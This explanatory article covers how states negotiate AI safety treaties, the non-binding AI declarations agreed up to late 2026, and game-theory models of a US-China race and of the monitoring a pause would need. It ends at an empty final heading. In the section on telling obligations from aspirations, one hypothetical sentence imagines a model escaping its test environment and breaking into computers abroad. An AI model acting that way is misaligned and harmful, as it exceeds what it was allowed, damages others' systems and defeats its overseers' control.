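# International agreements on AI safety: how states negotiate binding commitments, and why some talks stall or produce ineffective treaties

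## What is a binding agreement between states, and how is one made?

In an international agreement on AI safety, governments promise one another to limit or supervise artificial intelligence that could cause large-scale harm. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. Some of those promises changed what states did, some did not, and some negotiations never produced a text. The procedure for making an agreement is much the same for any technology, and an unwilling government can resist at many points in it.

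Two worries drive the demand for such an agreement on AI. The first is that the harm would spread beyond the country where it began. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the risks as falling on all of humanity, and lists engineered pandemics, a failure of military deterrence and, at the extreme, human extinction. The second is that a state that restrains itself will fall behind others that don't. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and his main example of a reason to leave an agreement is a state outside it acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members. A shared limit eases this worry only if each government believes the others will comply, which is the argument for a treaty rather than a statement of good intentions.

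### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Governments also call binding texts conventions, protocols, charters or agreements, and the title normally doesn't determine whether a text is binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, which is the test that causes arguments. They must also be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties. International law must govern the text, and the text must be in writing.

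Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Wikipedia's entry on the convention listed 118 ratifications in February 2026, and the United States was among the states that had not ratified. Not ratifying has a limited effect, because the convention largely wrote down customs that states already treated as law.

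A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal obligation, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, but a text's title does not settle whether it is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, according to the United Nations guide. The International Court of Justice also treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now working on how to distinguish binding from non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented the provisional answer of the Commission's drafting committee, which is that the common intention of the participants decides. A clause stating that the text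 is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other provisions can contradict it.

Drafters signal whether they intend a text to be binding through the words they choose. Hill (2024), in *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, lists the terms used in British practice. A treaty has "parties" that "shall" do things, and it "enters into force". A non-binding text has "participants" that "will" do things, and it "comes into effect". Delegations can therefore have good reason to spend a long time on one verb.

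### The stages of a treaty

The Vienna Convention's own history shows the usual order of events. According to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1969), the UN General Assembly called the conference in December 1966 and gave it a draft by the International Law Commission to work from. Delegations from 103 states came to Vienna in 1968, and from 110 states in 1969. They adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. The convention did not enter into force until January 1980.

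The Assembly's resolution was the mandate, the agreed instruction on what a negotiating body may discuss and produce. A reluctant state can refuse a mandate, or accept only one that allows discussion but not negotiation. Something close to this happened in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties failed to agree on a mandate for treaty negotiations. They told a group of experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

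Once they have a mandate, delegations submit proposals, and the chair or the secretariat merges them into a rolling text, a working draft in which square brackets mark wording not yet agreed. A line such as "Each party [shall] [should] report [annually] on its largest training runs" contains two open disputes, over whether reporting is mandatory and how often it is due. A state that wants to slow the talks can bracket words that everyone else thought were settled.

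Brackets around disputed wording tend to multiply, and the chair may eventually propose a compromise text that replaces each dispute with a guess at the middle ground. The chair offers this text as a package, so a delegation that reopens one clause invites the others to reopen theirs. An unwilling delegation can refuse to work from the chair's text and insist on returning to the bracketed draft.

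Adoption fixes the wording of a treaty. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Vienna conference adopted the convention itself by a vote, with 79 states in favour (American Society of International Law, *Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1969). Many arms control bodies have instead chosen consensus, under which a decision passes only if no participating state objects.

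Decisions by consensus are made without a vote. According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges the sense of the meeting, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if no delegation formally objects. Consensus differs from unanimity because a government can dislike parts of a text and still let it through. About 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. In the Assembly, a state that breaks consensus merely triggers a vote, but in a body that works only by consensus, a single state can block adoption. Under a two-thirds rule, a state needs enough allies to make up more than a third of the votes to do so.

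The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, went through both procedures within days. Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text at the final negotiating conference in March 2013, and because the rules required consensus, their objections blocked it. The General Assembly then adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts. Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so the vote established the text but placed no duty on the three objectors.

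A treaty binds a state only once the state consents, and for most important treaties consent takes two steps. The first is signature, which usually shows only that a government intends to proceed toward joining. Signing does create one obligation under Article 18, which is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until the state makes clear that it will not join. A reluctant state can therefore get credit for signing without ever joining.

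Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has approved the treaty. The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to win that approval and pass the laws the treaty requires. But the Vienna Convention sets no deadline for ratification, so a government can leave a signed treaty unratified for decades.

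A treaty starts to bind when it enters into force, and the negotiators write the conditions for this into the text. Most multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications. Some also require particular states to ratify, because a limit that leaves out the main possessors of a weapon would be worth little. Any one of those states can then keep the treaty from binding anyone by not ratifying it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, which the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* attributes to nine states that have not ratified it, including China, Russia and the United States.

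Many treaties provide for review conferences, at which the parties meet every few years to judge how the treaty is working and agree on next steps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) confines nuclear weapons to five recognised states and commits those five to pursue disarmament. Its spring 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reported. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had reached a fourth draft, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus, raising arms* (2026), but he decided not to put it forward for adoption, as quoted in Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026). The treaty stays in force after such a failure, so a party can block every new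 commitment at a review and remain a full member.

Technology changes faster than treaty texts, so parties sometimes need to amend a treaty or add a protocol, which is a later treaty with further obligations. Unless the treaty has its own rule, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives every party the right to take part in negotiating an amendment. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The others can keep to the original terms, which leaves two sets of obligations in force at the same time.

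Most arms treaties allow a state to withdraw after a notice period, and some, like the NPT, also require it to explain which extraordinary events led it to leave. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 permits withdrawal only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice. A dissatisfied party can leave, or can threaten to leave and bargain over the terms on which it stays. Other parties may dispute its right to leave. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

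### Reservations

A state can also join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention prohibits reservations that the treaty forbids or that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Otherwise, each of the other states can accept the reservation or object to it, and a state that doesn't object within twelve months is normally treated as having accepted it.

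A reservation changes the duties between two states in both directions. Suppose a treaty requires every party to admit inspectors from the others, state A makes a reservation against the inspection article, and state B accepts it. Neither A nor B may then inspect the other, but B and the remaining parties still owe inspections to each other. Even if B objected, the treaty would usually still apply between A and B. Allowing reservations brings in more members but makes their duties less uniform, which suits some subjects better than others. When a treaty has only a few parties, and each joined on the understanding that all would take on every duty, a reservation needs every party's acceptance under Article 20. Negotiators who fear that states will join without taking on the main duties can also ban reservations, though a reluctant state may then stay out.

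### Why nobody enforces treaties

Treaties have no enforcement system comparable to the courts and police that enforce contracts within a country. The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. International courts generally hear a case only if the states involved have accepted their authority. Even the Vienna Convention's procedure for disputes about ending or suspending a treaty usually leads to conciliation rather than a judgment.

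The injured parties must respond to a breach themselves. Under Article 60, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty after a serious breach if they agree unanimously. If one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own obligations alone. Arms limits are the standard example. When a rival breaks the limit, a state may lawfully stop observing it too, but doing so ends the restraint that the treaty existed to secure. States can add sanctions or other pressure if someone is willing to bear the burden. Finke assumes that in an AI agreement without technical means of stopping a violator, great powers would keep their word mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

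### Three kinds of failure

Some talks never begin. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties, works by consensus and has not negotiated one since the test-ban treaty of 1996. In a 2022 decision, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. UN News' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the deadlock unacceptable. The members have not agreed on what to negotiate, so there is no draft to revise.

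Other talks stall, which means the parties continue or suspend negotiations without progress towards an agreed text. It can be hard to tell a stall from a failure to begin. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, which looks like a stall, but they have never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. If the experts who meet in 2027 and 2028 produce a draft full of brackets, which mark disputed text, the talks will clearly have stalled. The distinction is useful because stalled talks need a compromise on the substance, whereas talks that have not begun need a mandate or another forum.

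The remaining kind of failure is a treaty that enters into force but does not change what states do. Sometimes only one promise fails in a treaty that otherwise works. The NPT obliges its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament, and the Arms Control Association argues that none of the five nuclear-armed members can credibly claim to be complying. The association campaigns for disarmament, so its verdict is not neutral. Open non-compliance is visible, but an ineffective treaty is much harder to recognise when everyone complies. If a treaty requires only what governments were already doing, they will all comply with it. Judging such a treaty requires an estimate of what its parties would have done without it.

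## What have states agreed about AI so far?

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how states develop frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Otherwise, governments have issued political declarations and created two United Nations bodies to study and discuss AI, and the United States and China have reached a few understandings. No one is responsible for judging whether the participants do what they agreed to.

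| Instrument | Date | Who joined | Who stayed out | Binding? | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI state | No | A shared understanding of frontier risks; further meetings | Nobody |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, including the US | China, which attended | No | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Nobody |
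| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Nov 2024 | US, China | Bilateral | No | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | About 60 states, including China and India | US, UK | No | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | Nobody |
| UN resolution on the AI panel and Dialogue | Aug 2025 | General Assembly, without a vote | US voted against the panel's members in 2026 | Sets up UN bodies; no limits on states | Yearly scientific reports; yearly discussion | The panel reviews evidence, not compliance |
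| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | Nearly 90 governments and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI state | No | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trust | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Sept 2026 | US, China | Bilateral | No | A meeting in November; a channel for incidents | Nobody |
| Paris Call | 9 Nov 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | No | Shared evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Nobody |
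| Shenzhen understanding | 19 Nov 2026 | US, China | Bilateral | No | Human involvement in military decisions | Nobody |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | 23 Nov 2026 | Issued by the summit | – | No | Investment in AI capacity in poorer countries | Nobody |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and other countries signed a declaration there recognising that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but accepted no limit on what they or their companies could build.

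The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. On paper the companies went further than the governments, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

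The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not take up the plan. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI, and the final statement set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Both countries, along with China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later, but that text dealt mainly with spreading access to AI, and its initiatives were voluntary.

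Over the four meetings the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the subject moved from catastrophic risk towards access and development. Each host set its own agenda, and India had its own reasons to put development first, so it doesn't follow that the texts lost substance because more states joined. But the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul still do not appear in any text that states have signed.

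### The UN bodies and the Bridgetown summit

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research in a yearly report, and the Assembly told them not to prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants, with the first session set for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Dialogue is meant to give every country a voice and the panel to give them all the same evidence to work from. Neither has a mandate to address military AI or negotiate a treaty.

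UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the government of Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly high-level week, up from three in 2017. At the close of the summit, Guterres called on states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

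The word "framework" leaves open whether the result would be a treaty. In his Security Council speech the next day, Guterres repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but for AI risk in general he again asked only for a framework. He cannot start negotiations himself, because only member states can give a mandate for them. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown. An AFP report in the Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

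According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, instead emphasized AI capacity in the Global South, which it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, to give poorer countries a basic supply of compute. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

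Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* cites a Finnish minister as saying that the summit heeded the call. But a government with no frontier developer of its own gives up nothing by promising to restrain training, and it would benefit from access to chips and testing skills. Such governments are likely to ask for both in any wider negotiation.

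### Washington and Beijing

The Chinese and American governments could limit most frontier development between them, so their bilateral talks matter more than their signatures on summit declarations. The talks began with nuclear weapons, and after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so the statement probably changed little in practice. It also did not specify what control requires, so it does not rule out an officer deciding on a launch within minutes, using a warning that an AI system has filtered and ranked.

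After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of what had been agreed. The Chinese list, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, which sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet has almost the same wording, which suggests that officials negotiated the sentences together. The two governments used different names for the technology, however. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

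The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government's published description of the dialogue mentions testing.

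Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They had taken much the same positions at the White House in September, when Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

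Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview after he returned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted three versions of it: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes; the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions"; and no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds has been involved.

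Bessent gave all three versions aloud, and AsiaOne mentioned no written text behind them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. That leaves Xi's general call for human control and Bessent's description of a narrower military promise. The two are compatible, but unless the governments wrote down their understanding, they will have no text to consult if they later disagree about what they settled in Shenzhen.

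The United States and China continued to compete that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

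### Telling an obligation from an aspiration

The September list and the Paris Call are both non-binding, and only some of their promises would change participants' behaviour even if kept. A useful way to identify those promises is to ask what a participant would have to do, or fail to do, for another to accuse it of breaking them.

In the September list, a breach would be easiest to spot in the one commitment with a date, an exchange in November 2026. But any meeting that month would satisfy it, whatever the officials discussed. The promise of an incident channel requires the two sides to set up a line of communication but does not specify when either must use it. Stan pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. If a Chinese company's model escaped its test environment and broke into computers abroad, Beijing could keep quiet without breaking the commitment.

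Unlike the September sentence, a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 specifies a triggering event, an action and a time limit. The treaty, which aims to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, requires each country to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A government that stayed silent after such an incident would clearly be in breach.

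Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, after a discussion with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada's website as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is non-binding under any of these titles. The text has no "shall" and no clause on entry into force, and companies signed it alongside governments.

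In the text's firmest promise, frontier developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could ask a company to demonstrate such a mechanism, and a company without one would be breaking the promise. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, but only those the evaluator considers "non-sensitive".

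The provision on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that refuses access can say that access was not appropriate, or that it had never given access before. Some signatories probably would not have signed without this wording, but it means that almost no refusal would count as a breach.

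A strongly worded commitment can require nothing. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but competent national authorities establish or recognise those standards, and where an authority has done neither, there is nothing to comply with. On cooperation over incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which does not oblige them to discuss the idea again.

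*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is unenforceable. That is fair as a description of the law, but the shutdown promise still gives employees, journalists and regulators something definite to hold a company to, and a regulator could later copy it into binding rules. The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The Dutch government names nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. Stanciuc lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide to the states because it comes from a signatory.

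### Why some governments stayed out

American officials have explained their reluctance to accept limits on AI by citing the risk to the industry and to the United States' lead. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com, and he stressed innovation again in Shenzhen. At home his administration has preferred voluntary promises. The Express Tribune reported that technology executives hosted by Trump in September agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety.

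The other reason is that the United States objects to international authority as such. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), so the two governments may well disagree there.

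Which agreements Washington could accept depends on which of these objections matters more to it. If it objected only to global institutions, it could accept strict limits in a bilateral deal with China. But if it mainly wants to protect its lead, it will refuse any limit that might narrow the gap, whoever runs the arrangement. Its behaviour so far fits both explanations. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and set up the dialogue with Beijing, neither of which restricts American companies. Bessent took part in the Paris Call discussion, but the United States did not sign.

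Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 for nearly the opposite reason, as it seems to have wanted a stronger text. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain also appears on the Dutch list for the Paris Call, which deals with loss of control and dangerous misuse, and this is consistent with that explanation.

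China gave less explanation for its absences. Its stated policy since 2023 has been that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and it signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, which had broad membership. The Paris Call builds on work by narrower groups. It lists the G7's Hiroshima process and the G7 meeting in Evian among its foundations, and China belongs to neither. Beijing may have been unwilling to endorse standards that began in a group it cannot join. This is an inference from the text and from China's general position, and it would not explain why China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

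## When can two rivals keep a bargain to hold back?

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its own AI development. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, has two well-known models of their situation. A limit would be harder to keep under one model than under the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose whether to pause development or race. Each state would most like to race while the other pauses, then for both to pause, then for both to race, and would least like to pause alone. Racing wins the lead if the rival pauses and avoids falling behind if the rival races. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred that both pause. Promises to pause don't help, because each state still does better by breaking its own.

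*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety loses security immediately if its rival keeps going, while the danger from unsafe systems comes later.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare, and the one who stays behind then gets nothing. Each prefers the stag as long as the other stays. If the AI race is like this, each state most wants both to pause, and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. Reassurance could then be enough to secure a pause.

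In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show that the race to AGI is a stag hunt, though it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match the best humans at every cognitive task. They start from the usual payoffs and revise them one argument at a time. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
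|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of both states racing because haste raises the risk of losing control of AI, preventive war and nuclear instability, which would harm the winner too. They lower the value of racing while the other state holds back because domination probably requires a large lead, and a losing rival can steal models or sabotage data centres. They raise the value of a joint pause because states that cooperate can share safety research and check on each other.

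The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last change, which makes cooperation worth more than winning. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, since its payoff is the same if the rival pauses and higher if the rival races. Part of the extra value of cooperation in the last row comes from verification and enforcement that do not exist yet, so the table is better evidence that a good agreement would be worth keeping than that one would be easy to reach. Even in the last row, a state that expects its rival to race will race too. If the numbers are taken literally, it should hold back only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

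### What would decide between the two pictures

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the rivals are, and how uncertain each is about whether superintelligence is possible.

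Both states pause without needing an agreement if a loss of control would be bad enough, and both race if it matters less to them than a rival's victory. Racing is most likely when they are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety could then decide who wins. Some cases between these two are a stag hunt, in which each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In others, the leader would pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether the technology will work.

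Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar division using a different model. Their players are two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone. If it is high, only restraint is. In between, both are possible, so what each company expects of the other matters. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

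Two states may also have nothing to bargain about. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Without a risk of disaster, both are better off racing, which game theorists call deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma once the maximum risk of disaster passes about 13%. A government that puts the risk well below such a threshold would see a treaty as a pure loss.

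These results all depend on how likely and how bad governments think a disaster would be, and on how much they expect a winner to gain. Nobody has measured either. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government actions. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The polls measure the public's views rather than governments', and Donald Trump's warnings in Shenzhen about regulation suggest that his government still puts more weight on leading than on the danger.

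### How much monitoring a pause would need

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) starts from the prisoner's dilemma and asks how much monitoring a pause would need to hold. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their frontier AI while they continue safety research. Either can attempt a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limit.

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs follow:

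- Both pause: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- It breaks out and gets no answer: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- It waits while the rival advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0.

Suppose monitoring would expose a breakout at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window, w, the time the other country has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme, which it prefers to waiting because R is larger than S, and the cheater gets 1.0. If no finding comes in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

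The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country will therefore comply if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, or equivalently m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w.

With these payoffs, ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. That rate gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, which is just enough for the risk of the payoff dropping from 3.2 to 1.0 to cancel the gain from cheating.

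Both countries must also find the agreement worth the cost of monitoring. The agreement is worth C − R = 1.5 more to each of them than a race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each unit of m, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The monitoring they need reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, so they will not agree if the window is shorter.

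The window starts longer than that but shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI has improved, because data centres continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins in month 18 has eight times the compute of one that began on the first day and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of the monitoring needed | What remains of the 1.5 gained by not racing |
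|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries can no longer sustain a voluntary agreement. At month 24 they could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost each of them more than the agreement is worth. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed pause between the United States and China, would last five years.

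Cheaper monitoring postpones the deadline because the countries can afford more findings and therefore need a shorter window. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. At twice the cost, they would need a window of almost 14 months, which is more than they have on the first day, so there is no agreement. A slow response brings the deadline forward. If restarting a paused programme takes two months, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but this result suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

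The deadline comes much earlier for rivals that are closer together. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at Gan's baseline cost. American restrictions on chip exports may therefore make a pause easier to police by slowing the follower, but they also give China a reason to reject a pause.

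### What the model leaves open

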